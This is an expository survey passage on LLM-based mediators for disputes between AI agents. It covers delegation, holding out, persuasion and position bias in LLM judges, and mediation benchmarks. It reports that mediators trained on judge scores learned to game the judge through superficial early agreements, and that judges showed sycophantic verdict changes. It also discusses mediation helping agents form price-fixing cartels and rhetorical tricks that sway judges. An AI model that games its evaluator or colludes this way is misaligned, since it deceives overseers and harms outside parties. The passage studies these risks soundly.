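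Traffic meets these requirements well. The routes are known, and a driver can let a navigation system choose one. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied mediators that choose routes for the agents that let them. They found a natural class of mediators that can achieve fair and efficient outcomes, which are stable even if several agents try to deviate together.

#### One kind of gaming disappears

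In the running example, A gained 6.6 points from the equal-gain rule by reporting weights of 25, 45 and 30. A can't gain this way from a delegation mediator whose rule depends only on who delegates, because agents don't report weights to it. A can refuse to delegate, but then B's bookings stay where they are and A has at most the 50 points it started with.

According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that if a mediator that collects messages from the players can make it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, then a mediator that only registers who has delegated can do so too. In symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, players can always reach the best total payoff this way.

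Misreporting becomes a problem again when the right decision depends on something only one party knows. If the mediator should give A the weekend only in weeks when A has a deadline, it has to ask A about its deadlines, and A could lie. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes between a weak mediator, to which players can lie about their private information, and a strong one, which can verify what they report. A and B would need a strong mediator, such as one that can check deadlines in the project calendar.

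The parties can also manipulate the choice of rule, just as they could when they ranked packages. If A proposes a mediator for the equal-gain deal and B proposes one for the Nash deal, each has a reason to approve only its own proposal, which leaves the choice to chance. CoopEval hardly tests this conflict. In all four of its games, full cooperation gives every player the same score, so the players had to find a design that worked but didn't have to agree on who should benefit more.

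#### Why open-ended disputes are a poor fit

A published rule has to state in advance what the mediator will do in every case. With two players and two possible moves, it needs only two entries. But an open-ended dispute can change while the parties discuss it. When A and B discovered that weekday nights were a separate issue, a better trade became possible, and a rule written earlier would not have included it. If the parties are arguing about the wording of a contract, there may be no list of moves to delegate.

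A delegation mediator is more useful at the end of such a dispute. After an ordinary mediator has helped A and B find a trade and write it down, the delegation mediator takes control of the bookings and exchanges them only if both sides have delegated, much as an escrow service holds a payment until the goods arrive. The agents in Ng and Shen's market similarly negotiated each trade themselves and delegated only its execution.

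### When the players should not cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude against others, and one of CoopEval's own games is an example. In its version of the traveller's dilemma, the players are two sellers who each set a price. "Cooperation" means that both charge the highest price, which would make them a cartel from their customers' point of view. Mediation raised the average score in this game from 2.2 to 4.0 points, and to the maximum of 5 after selection.

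The models' instructions mentioned only numbers and points, so the models could not tell that they were fixing prices. Some might refuse if they knew, but CoopEval did not test this. An agent that sees only a table of payoffs can't tell whether the points come from reducing waste or from taking money from someone else.

A delegation mediator could make a cartel more stable than one that relies on promises. If both sellers delegate, the mediator sets the high price for both. If only one does, it sets the low price for that seller, so the other can't win customers by undercutting it. But the published rule would be good evidence against the sellers. Pricing agents that learn to collude on their own may leave no record of an agreement, whereas the mediator's rule contains both the high price and the threat that protects it. The operator of a delegation mediator should therefore let a representative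 of the affected outsiders read the rule before the mediator acts.

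## Influence without false reports: holding out, persuasion and the choice of agent

Parties cannot influence a delegation mediator that only registers who has delegated, either by arguing or by holding out. An ordinary mediator reads the parties' arguments and makes a new proposal when they refuse, so even a party that reports its weights honestly can use these tactics to move the compromise in its favour.

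### Holding out

Suppose A and B have agreed that A gets the weekend and B gets the engineer, but each wants all the weekday time. A mediator that splits the difference between their current demands proposes half each, which gives (65, 60). B accepts and A refuses. If the mediator treats half as B's new demand, the next midpoint gives A three quarters, or (72.5, 50). If B accepts and A refuses again, the next proposal gives A seven eighths, or (76.3, 45). B has lost 15 points by accepting each proposal while A refused, even though A said nothing false about its preferences.

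The same thing happens more gradually when both sides concede. If A gives up a fraction *a* of the remaining gap in each round and B gives up a fraction *b*, A concedes *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the original gap in total. If B concedes twice as fast as A, B gives up two thirds of the weekday time, and the outcome is (70, 53.3). A mediator that optimizes for the quickest agreement makes this worse, because it asks for the next concession from whichever party is more likely to grant it.

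Patience does benefit LLM agents that bargain without a mediator. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 such negotiations over a supply contract. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each agent's prompt included both sides' *discount factors*, which set how much value a profit loses with each extra round. A factor of 0.9 means a loss of 10%, and a factor of 0.4 means a loss of 60%.

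When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got 70.9% of the surplus if their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% if the values were reversed. The experiment's four main factors explained only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The company that made the model also mattered but was not one of the four factors. The buyer's average share ranged from 40% with OpenAI's models to 70% with Alibaba's.

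Stronger models also held out longer. GPT-5.2 sellers facing GPT-5-mini buyers settled after 2.46 rounds on average and earned $931. With the roles swapped, GPT-5-mini sellers settled after 2.03 rounds and earned $680. GPT-5.2 may also have made better offers, so holding out longer may not fully explain its higher earnings.

A principal can prompt its agent to be more patient than the principal is. When a seller's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most with a prompted factor of 0.9. This comes close to a false report, because the buyer also learned the prompted figure. But when a buyer's real factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more if the prompt made them less patient.

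These results come from direct bargaining, so we can't tell from them how far an LLM mediator would give way to a stubborn party. There is some reason to worry, because LLM agents lose so little by waiting. A round takes them seconds, and when Liang and Xu removed the discount factors from the prompts, negotiations grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds.

#### Making refusal less profitable

The mediator can calculate its proposal from the parties' weights and fallbacks instead of their demands. The Nash deal stays at (55, 73.3) however often A refuses, so A gains nothing by refusing as long as the mediator doesn't give in. But this gives A a reason to misreport its weights.

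A mediator that doesn't know the weights can keep acceptances private. For example, it asks A and B separately whether they would accept half of the weekday time. If only B says yes, the mediator doesn't tell A and doesn't use B's answer to work out the next proposal.

It could also reward flexibility, like the fixed procedure that Poudel and colleagues tried on their power network. Suppose B accepts half of the weekday time, and its demand then counts for two thirds of the average. The next proposal gives A two thirds of the weekday time instead of three quarters, for an outcome of (70, 53.3). A still gains by holding out, though less than before. B also has a reason to inflate its first demand so that it has something to concede.

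Liang and Xu recommend final-offer procedures and a cap on the number of rounds to limit delay, but they did not test either. The effect of a cap depends on what happens after the last round. If the last midpoint takes effect, A should hold out to the end. If the talks fail and both sides get nothing, holding out is riskier for A, but B may still concede first.

### Persuasion

Some influence is legitimate because it gives the mediator useful information, as when A explains that a customer's job will miss its deadline without the weekend. Influence is a problem if A would have got less by sending a less eloquent agent with the same facts, or by speaking second.

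*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured both effects in legal disputes, using 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four LLMs of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups of the same or other LLMs acted as the judge. The LLM judges ruled for one party instead of looking for a compromise.

Each advocate model argued for either side at random, so it should have won 50% of the time if only the merits mattered. The more successful advocate in each pair won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

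Better legal content explains part of this. Advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won slightly more often than copies of themselves that hadn't. The judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last, so the judges were responding to something that these human experts didn't notice.

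The table shows how often five of the judges changed their verdicts in three tests. In the first, the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. In the other two, the judge first decided the case without hearing any arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result. The judge read this argument afresh in one test and received it as a reply to its own verdict in the other.

| Judge | Order reversed | One-sided argument, read afresh | One-sided argument, as a reply |
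|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Some of the changes in the first column are random. Even without arguments, Gemini gave its less common verdict 8% of the time, so the order may have had little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 3% of the time, so chance is less likely to explain its 18%.

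The last column is closest to the situation where a mediator has made a proposal and one party objects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its mind in this situation as when it read the same kind of argument afresh. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which has less effect when two sides want opposite things. A mediator should therefore wait for both parties' criticism before revising a draft, and be especially careful after a private conversation with one of them.

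#### Order, length and tone

Whether it is better to speak first or last depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first of two answers on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant preference. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, GPT-4o-mini instead favoured the second option in 83% of the cases where the order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had many more such cases and favoured the second option in 87% of them. A party would need to test the mediator's model on similar disputes to know whether to speak first or last.

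These effects are largest when the options are close in quality, according to research summarised in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a problem for mediation, where the hard choice is often between two reasonable deals, such as (55, 73.3) and (62.9, 62.9).

The order in which proposals arrive can affect an LLM agent's choice much more than their order in a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested LLM agents that shopped for their users among sellers' agents. With three identical businesses, the order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models' choices. But these models chose the first business to send a proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and some always accepted it without waiting for the others. These agents were buyers with a purchase to complete, so a neutral mediator may behave differently. A mediator can remove the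 risk of favoring the first party to respond by reading neither position until both parties have submitted theirs.

Adding arguments does not reliably help a side win. In the legal experiment, five of the 20 judges significantly favoured the side with more arguments, and three favoured the side with fewer. Long arguments can also be harder for a model to judge. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models given plain instructions were best at ranking short arguments, although worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of length.

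*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) lists seven rhetorical techniques that can influence LLM judges, including flattery, appeals to authority and claims that most people agree. Models differ in how well they resist such tactics. In the shopping experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to invented awards and reviews, while GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to them.

However, a mediator that learns to ignore a pushy or confident tone could still be misled, because a calm, wrong explanation may do as much damage as an emphatic one. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models rated how much persuasive rhetoric there was in 41 kinds of misleading explanation given to judges of questions about images. The ratings had almost no relation to how far the judges went wrong.

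Text that tries to instruct the mediator is a security problem, and the operator should make sure the mediator treats everything the parties write as evidence, never as a command.

#### Reducing the effect of presentation

The usual remedy for order effects is to run the comparison twice, swapping the options the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends calling the result a tie if the two verdicts differ. A mediator can instead average its proposals from the two orders. If it would give A half of the weekday time after reading A first but a quarter after reading B first, it can propose three eighths, which gives an outcome of (61.3, 65).

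Some evidence for this approach comes from a related task. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied LLMs that choose a score from a list, and found that a few random reorderings of the list reduced the error from position bias for most models. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for models that started with a strong bias.

Swapping the order won't help against a better advocate, which can win from either position. Suttle and Lillis had already randomised the order when they measured the advocates' win rates. A stronger safeguard is to have code apply a fixed rule to the LLM's estimates of the weights, fallbacks and constraints. An argument then affects the proposal only if it changes one of those estimates.

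Persuasion can even backfire under such a rule. If A argues so persuasively for the weekend that the mediator overestimates how much it matters to A, the equal-gain rule gives A less weekday time. But an agent that understands the rule could use its arguments to shift the mediator's estimates in its favor.

The operator could also ban free text and let the agents exchange only numbers. When Liang and Xu did this, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the available value that the agents captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The differences between companies' models persisted, so language alone cannot explain why some models do better than others. In the running example, a ban on text would have kept the parties from discovering that B hardly uses the cluster on weekday nights.

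### Choosing which agent to send

If stronger advocates win more often, each principal has a reason to send one. The mediator's model may matter too. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research showing that LLM judges favour their own text, perhaps because it is more familiar to them. A principal who knows which model the mediator runs on might therefore choose the same one for its agent. The operator can prevent this by running the mediator on a model that neither principal's agent uses.

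In direct bargaining, the best choice of agent depends on the opponent and the role. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 79.0% of the surplus when it bought from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and Qwen got 61.2% when it bought from Gemini. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from its opening offers, in which it claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. If a mediator splits the difference, an opening like this would help the agent even before it held out.

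Requiring both sides to use the same model would not make them equal. The buyer got 91.4% of the surplus when Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, but 37.9% when GPT-5.2 did. An operator that wants neither side to have an advantage has to test the models in both roles.

A weak agent can also accept a deal that loses money. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, one party accepted such a deal in 36.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse. This never happened when one of the three most capable models bargained with a copy of itself, and it happened in only 3 of the 1,440 negotiations between different models from this group. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of each party's profit before a deal takes effect. In the running example, the check would compare each party's score with its fallback.

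#### When both principals choose badly

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should begin before the agents meet, when principals decide which agents to send. In their example, two principals are about to negotiate a contract. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and principal 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The numbers, which are invented, are each principal's gain after paying for its agent, with principal 1's gain first.

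| | 1: strong | 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 2: strong, no tool | (3.91, 4.23) | (4.84, 2.24) |
| 2: cheap, no tool | (3.41, 4.81) | (4.62, 3.85) |
| 2: strong, with tool | (2.82, 4.64) | (4.05, 2.36) |
| 2: cheap, with tool | (2.51, 5.04) | (3.90, 3.90) |

Principal 1 does better with the cheap model in every row. In both columns, principal 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool. So they end up at (3.90, 3.90), although both would have done better with strong models and no tool, at (3.91, 4.23).

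Banning the tool changes the result to (4.62, 3.85). The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table, but principal 2 loses 0.05. When both models are cheap, the tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract. Principal 2 still wants it because the tool raises its share from 45% to 53%. If the gains are in money, principal 1 could pay 0.10 to principal 2 for accepting the ban, leaving them at (4.52, 3.95). Alternatively, a mediator could ban the tool and require strong models. Both principals would then get at least slightly more than 3.90 without any payment, but the total would be only 8.14.

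A mediator can also steer the choice by promising a bonus it never has to pay. In another invented example, two principals choose whether their agents will negotiate in free text or in a structured format. They get (5, 3) if both choose free text, (3, 5) if both choose the structured format, and lose 2 each if their choices don't match. Suppose the mediator promises a bonus of 8 to a principal that chooses free text while the other does not. Free text is then better for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and neither collects the bonus. If the mediator also cares about fairness, it can instead pick the format by coin toss and recommend it to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average.

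#### A test on bargaining data

For a more realistic case, Madmon and Tennenholtz used GLEE, a collection of results from bargaining between LLM agents. It gives each side's average gain for every pairing of 13 models, across many versions of the game. They treated these averages as the payoffs of two principals, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model. In the only equilibrium without mediation, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their combined gain is about 0.073.

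They then calculated the effect of two kinds of mediation:

- If the platform allows only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total rises by about 11%.
- If it recommends a pair of models and offers vouchers on the condition that both principals follow the recommendation, the total rises by about 30%, to 0.095. The vouchers cost 0.007, so the increase is about 20% after subtracting them.

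The first result is fragile. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays on the list, a second equilibrium appears in which both principals choose it, and the total is lower than with no restriction. A platform that limits the choice of models without good data on how they perform together could therefore make the outcome worse. The models are also old, and the platform would need new data whenever one of them changed.

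The bargaining in the data was real, but no principals chose models, received vouchers or reacted to a ban. The case study shows what could happen if principals knew all the average gains and responded perfectly. The negotiations also had no mediator, so the case study can't show whether choosing agents more carefully would improve an LLM mediator's proposals.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that such interventions could discourage innovation, or take an advantage away from a principal that did well without them. They suggest, among other things, requiring that nobody end up worse off. The ban on the price tool would not meet this requirement unless principal 1 paid compensation. A director can impose the ban on two teams anyway, but a separate company could refuse to take part.

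A limit on models or tools also needs enforcement, because a company can change its agent's model without being noticed. A platform that runs both agents can check which models and tools they use, but a mediator that only receives their messages has to rely on what the principals tell it.

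## Measured quality when the disputants are LLM agents

Researchers can measure how much a mediator adds by running the same dispute with and without one and comparing the results. This is easy with LLM agents because they can repeat a dispute from the same starting point as often as needed, but choosing what to compare is harder.

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of disputes in which every party accepts a deal. Partial agreement counts as failure, so if A and B settle the weekend and the engineer's hours but deadlock over the weekday time, their dispute scores the same as one in which they settled nothing.

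*Consensus* measures partial progress. A judge, usually another LLM, rates how close the parties are on each issue, and the average rating becomes a score between 0 and 1. But A and B would also score 1 if they agreed on the (50, 20) deal, in which each party takes the wrong issues. To measure joint gains or fairness, researchers need to know what each outcome is worth to each party. Timing measures, such as how soon the mediator speaks after the talks go wrong, describe the mediator's behaviour rather than the deal.

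*Consensus gain* compares a mediated run with an unmediated run of the same dispute:

(mediated consensus − unmediated consensus) / (1 − unmediated consensus)

If consensus is 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. Going from 0.85 to 0.9 is also a gain of 33%, because only 0.15 of disagreement was left to resolve. Losses can be much larger. Lowering consensus from 0.9 to 0.8 is a gain of −100%, which cancels out three gains of 33%.

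### Forty disputes that failed without help

*SoCRATES*, from June 2026, applies this measure to disputes that LLM agents could not settle alone. A search agent found real public disputes on the web, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each with fictional names as a negotiation over up to four issues. In one dispute, modelled on the closure of a New York hospital, the hospital's operator and a state regulator have to agree on emergency care, investment in neighbouring hospitals, job guarantees, and whether the chief executive should apologise for cutting services early. Each party has hidden weights for the issues that sum to 100.

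DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties. The researchers ran every dispute three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse, either because a party walked away or because the talks reached 100 turns. They collected 40 such disputes, five from each of eight domains, and created 15 versions of each. One version was the original, and the others each changed one thing:

- Three versions gave the parties a competing, avoiding or accommodating attitude.
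- One added a third party.
- One made the history of the dispute five times as long.
- Three made both parties calm, both easily upset, or one of each.
- Six gave the parties American, Chinese or Korean cultural profiles in different pairings.

Eight models each mediated all 600 disputes. At every turn, the mediator decided whether to speak before the next party did. The table shows the consensus gain across all versions, the median gain in three runs of the original disputes, and how often each mediator spoke.

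| Mediator | Gain, all versions | Gain, original disputes | Share of turns on which it spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 48.4% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9% | 50.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7% | 55.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21.0% | 44.4% | 16.4% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 20.4% | 35.4% | 14.6% |
| Solar Pro 3 | 19.9% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
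| Qwen3-30B | 15.7% | 40.3% | 31.1% |

The best mediator closed about a third of the gap overall, although Qwen3-235B closed more than half of it on the original disputes. Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B spoke on nearly a third of the turns, started earliest and responded fastest when consensus fell, but they had the two lowest overall gains.

The results also varied with the subject of the dispute. On average, the mediators closed 41.3% of the gap in disputes over transactions and 35.6% in healthcare. In the other six domains, the average ranged from 16.6% to 25.4%. It was lowest for disputes within an organisation, the running example's domain, where GPT-5.4-mini did best at 29.5%. Each domain contains only five disputes, so one unusually difficult dispute could change its average noticeably.

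#### Where mediation made things worse

Qwen3-30B's average gain was −7.9% in transactional disputes, where every other mediator did best, and −1.2% in legal ones. But in healthcare it closed 48.6% of the gap, more than any other mediator. The formula penalises losses heavily, so a few disputes that went badly may explain the negative averages.

The parties' attitude had the largest effect. Depending on the mediator, the gain was 18.9 to 64.1 points lower than on the original disputes when the parties were competing, and 13.8 to 66.8 points lower when they were accommodating. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop both times. Subtracting those drops from its 55.8% gain on the original disputes leaves about −8% with competing parties and −11% with accommodating ones.

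The gain formula may partly explain why mediators did so badly with parties that put each other's interests first. Such parties may get close to agreement on their own, which leaves the mediator little room to raise consensus and much more room to lower it. If the mediator reminds them of a disagreement they had been willing to overlook, even a small fall in consensus produces a large negative gain.

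The selection of disputes may also exaggerate the drops. A dispute with an even chance of settling on its own fails three times in a row one time in eight, so some of the 40 might have settled on a fourth try without a mediator. If the failed runs also served as the baseline for the original disputes, as the description suggests, part of the mediators' apparent gain on those disputes is due to luck. The changed versions had new unmediated runs that were not selected for failure.

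The other changes had less consistent effects. Every mediator did worse when both parties were easily upset, but several kept their original score when both were calm. Adding a third party lowered scores far more for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 than for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Cultural profiles made the smallest difference, with scores falling as the profiles moved further from American norms. The results on attitude are the most relevant to two agents dividing GPU time, because their principals may well tell them to compete, but they have little reason to imitate a temper or a national culture.

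### Deciding when to speak

Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, compared two ways of building a mediator that chooses its own moments to intervene. Their "generic" mediator had one simple prompt for deciding whether to speak and another for deciding what to say. Their "social" mediator used a more elaborate procedure:

1. It looked for four kinds of trouble: different interpretations of the facts, negative emotions such as distrust, errors in reasoning, and poor communication.
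2. It scored how urgently the trouble required a response, and spoke only if the score exceeded a threshold.
3. It considered three possible strategies, inspired by four styles of human mediation, and rated how well each would address the trouble.
4. It wrote a message based on the best one.

If A keeps repeating that it needs the weekend while B keeps explaining why it needs the weekdays, a mediator of this kind should recognise that they are talking past each other and point out that their demands are compatible.

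Claude Sonnet 4 agents played the parties in six teaching cases from Harvard Law School, including one about a contract for a new drug. GPT-4.1 judged how much the parties agreed. The measure was *consensus change*, the average consensus over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Unlike consensus gain, it includes any progress the parties would have made on their own. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations per case.

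| Parties' attitude | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| None assigned | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

Competing parties were the hardest setting. Consensus there rose by 10.65 points with the social mediator and by 7.01 with the generic one, which was hardly better than no mediator. The social mediator's advantage over no mediator was 3.8 points, which would be a gain of less than 8% if the unmediated talks had ended at a consensus of 0.5.

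Both mediators did worse than no mediator when the parties avoided difficult topics. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is forming. When the parties had no assigned attitude, mediation made almost no difference. The social mediator helped competing parties about as much as accommodating ones, whereas in *SoCRATES* both attitudes reduced every mediator's gain. The studies used different disputes, models and measures, so it is unclear whether stubborn agents benefit more or less from mediation than others.

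The social mediator also responded sooner when consensus fell. Its average delay was 3.71 seconds with competing parties, compared with 15.98 for the generic mediator. (The paper defines the delay in turns but reports it in seconds, so the ratio is more informative than the numbers themselves.)

Messages that looked skilful did not reliably bring the parties closer. GPT-4.1 rated how well each message addressed the four kinds of trouble, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with how consensus developed afterwards. Consensus often fell after a highly rated message. Some parties rejected good suggestions, and some messages brought out disagreements that the parties had to face before settling them.

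The best time to intervene depends on the dispute. In *SoCRATES*, messages sent early, before the parties' positions had hardened, were more effective when the parties were competing or easily upset. Later messages worked better when there were three parties or a long history, perhaps because a summary is more useful once the parties have discussed a lot.

#### A test of timing alone

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models could recognise the right moment to intervene. GPT-4o-mini generated 1,661 conversations between speakers from different countries. Each conversation began on a neutral topic, and at a random turn the researchers instructed the speakers to disagree about something culturally sensitive. In one conversation, speakers from Cyprus and Singapore clash over what makes a good neighbour.

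Six models then read 158 of these conversations and chose the turn at which a mediator should step in. The right answer was always one of six turns, so a random choice among them would be correct 16.7% of the time.

| Model | Chose the right turn | Chose too early |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 66.0% |
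| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 79.9% |

Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate. All except Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose turns with fewer signs of conflict than the rest of the conversation. They seemed to favour early turns regardless of what the speakers said.

Further training on 1,503 such conversations raised the accuracy of the three smallest models to between 91.8% and 98.1%. Models can therefore learn the task, but the "right" turn was the one at which the speakers received their instruction to disagree, so the models may partly have learned how GPT-4o-mini starts an argument when told to. A dispute between A and B might also have several good moments for a proposal, or none.

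Lee and colleagues also tested what the mediators said at the right turn. Another model placed the speakers on a six-stage scale, from denying cultural differences to fully integrating other perspectives. The score reflected how far the speakers advanced over the rest of the conversation. The mediators averaged between 0.68 and 1.44 without guidance, and between 0.74 and 1.54 with guidelines for each stage. The reference messages in the dataset averaged 1.64.

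In three of the models, the researchers could read the speaker's current stage from the model's internal activity almost perfectly before the model began to write. Without the guidelines, the stage became harder to recover from the last layers by the time the model finished its message. The models apparently encoded the stage but did not fully use it in their replies, so a more explicit prompt may help some mediators more than extra knowledge would.

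The experiment also showed that a mediator can look effective because its interruption prevented the dispute it was supposed to resolve. When a model intervened before the planned disagreement, the conversation continued without the instruction that would have started the disagreement. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.99 for interventions at the wrong time and 0.66 for those at the right time.

### Agreement that is only superficial

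Parties may accept a proposal without being happy with it. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used their AgentMediation system to examine this in more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 played both the parties and the mediator. The mediator heard each side, received the facts of the case, proposed a solution and discussed it with the parties for up to five rounds. A case counted as a success only if every party accepted the final solution.

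The table shows what happened when all the parties in a case had the same attitude. The last three columns are scores out of 100.

| Parties' attitude | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Risk of litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
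| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Accommodating parties agreed almost as often as collaborating ones and reached nearly the same level of consensus. But they were less satisfied than parties with no assigned attitude, even though the latter's success rate was 15 points lower. An LLM agent that is agreeable by default might behave the same way without being instructed to, which would leave its principal worse off. A high agreement rate may therefore result more from the agents' compliance than from the mediator.

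One competing party lowered the success rate from 82% to 29%, and the rate fell to 11% when all parties competed. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence of *group polarisation*, the tendency of people in a group to adopt more extreme positions. But two stubborn parties would be harder to reconcile than one even if neither became more extreme during the talks. The results show more clearly that a single competitive agent can cause most of the drop in success.

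Success also varied with the cause of the dispute. It fell to 47% when the researchers rewrote the case descriptions to emphasise conflict over resources, and to 36% when they emphasised misconduct such as deception. Two teams competing for GPUs may therefore be harder to reconcile than the average pair in this database.

All of these comparisons included a mediator, so they don't show how much it contributed. In the test of the mediator's expertise, DeepSeek-V3 cited 35.9% of the laws that human experts had cited when it had a legal search tool, compared with 30.0% without it. The test didn't measure whether a better-informed mediator got more agreements.

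#### When the mediator learns to please the judge

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tracked how each party's attitude changed during the talks. The researchers collected 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation and used LLMs to turn them into dialogues. The dataset labels each of the mediator's messages with one of 11 categories, such as asking a party to see the other's point of view or deliberately staying vague about who is to blame. It also places each party in one of four ordered states, inspired by a theory of how people change their behaviour.

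The researchers' measure, the *mean attribute difference* (MAD), is the average number of states that a party advances during a case. If A advances two states and B stays where it is, the MAD is 1.

LLMs played the parties in the tests, and another LLM decided whether the mediator had resolved the dispute within 20 turns. Five general-purpose models, each tested with four kinds of prompt, succeeded in 67.5% to 85.9% of cases. Two models specialised in law did worse, at 53.9% to 66.5%. They could retrieve relevant laws, but often gave generic replies or irrelevant information.

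Wei and colleagues also trained their own mediator, ProMediAgent, which uses a small model to choose a strategy and Qwen2.5-7B to write the message. Its success rate was 68.9% without training, compared with 67.7% when strategies were chosen at random, and 76.9% after training on the dataset's cases. Further training on simulated disputes, with higher rewards when an LLM judge rated the dispute closer to a resolution, raised the success rate to 90.7%.

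The practice stage raised the MAD by only about 2%, to 0.99. Qwen2.5-7B reached 1.09 with feedback from another AI but resolved only 76.7% of cases. The researchers found that mediators could exploit the judge by securing a superficial agreement and ending the case before addressing every party's claims.

The danger will grow if developers train mediators on such scores. Microsoft Research proposes using Liu and colleagues' measures as training rewards. A mediator trained this way might learn to raise the judge's consensus score without improving the deal. In a dispute over resources, a safer reward would be based on what the signed division is worth to each party, which ordinary code can calculate if the developers know the true weights.

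### How far to trust the judges

All five studies use LLM judges for at least some of their results. The judge in *SoCRATES* rates each issue only at the turns that affect it and keeps the previous score otherwise. Its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of two human experts on 1,844 excerpts from 144 conversations. The correlation was 0.80 for the final excerpt of each conversation, which is closest to what consensus gain measures.

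These correlations are strong, but the "experts" were two graduate students who were not professional negotiators, though a researcher with academic training in negotiation supervised them. A correlation also shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If the judge rated every conversation too generously by the same amount, the consensus gains would change without affecting the correlation.

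A correlation of 0.80 means the students' ratings account for about 64% of the variation in the judge's final scores. That is probably enough to tell a mediator with a gain of 34% from one with a gain of 16% over 600 disputes, but not to rank GPT-5.4-mini above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the researchers replaced the judge with Qwen3-235B, the average gain rose only from 25.9% to 26.5%. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.79 for consensus gain but only 0.41 for the speed of the mediators' responses, so claims about which mediator responds fastest are less reliable.

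In a test by Liu and colleagues, people agreed with the judge they used in 91% of cases about which of two excerpts showed more consensus. On the conversations in *SoCRATES*, the same method's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the two experts' ratings. The researchers attribute this to the method scoring issues that nobody was discussing at that point. Comparing two excerpts is also easier than following consensus through a whole conversation.

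A judge may also favour messages from its own model. When Liu and colleagues compared three mediators on one case, GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the GPT-4.1 mediator's messages 4.84 out of 5 on average and o4-mini's 3.87. But consensus rose slightly more with o4-mini (9.34 points) than with GPT-4.1 (8.99).

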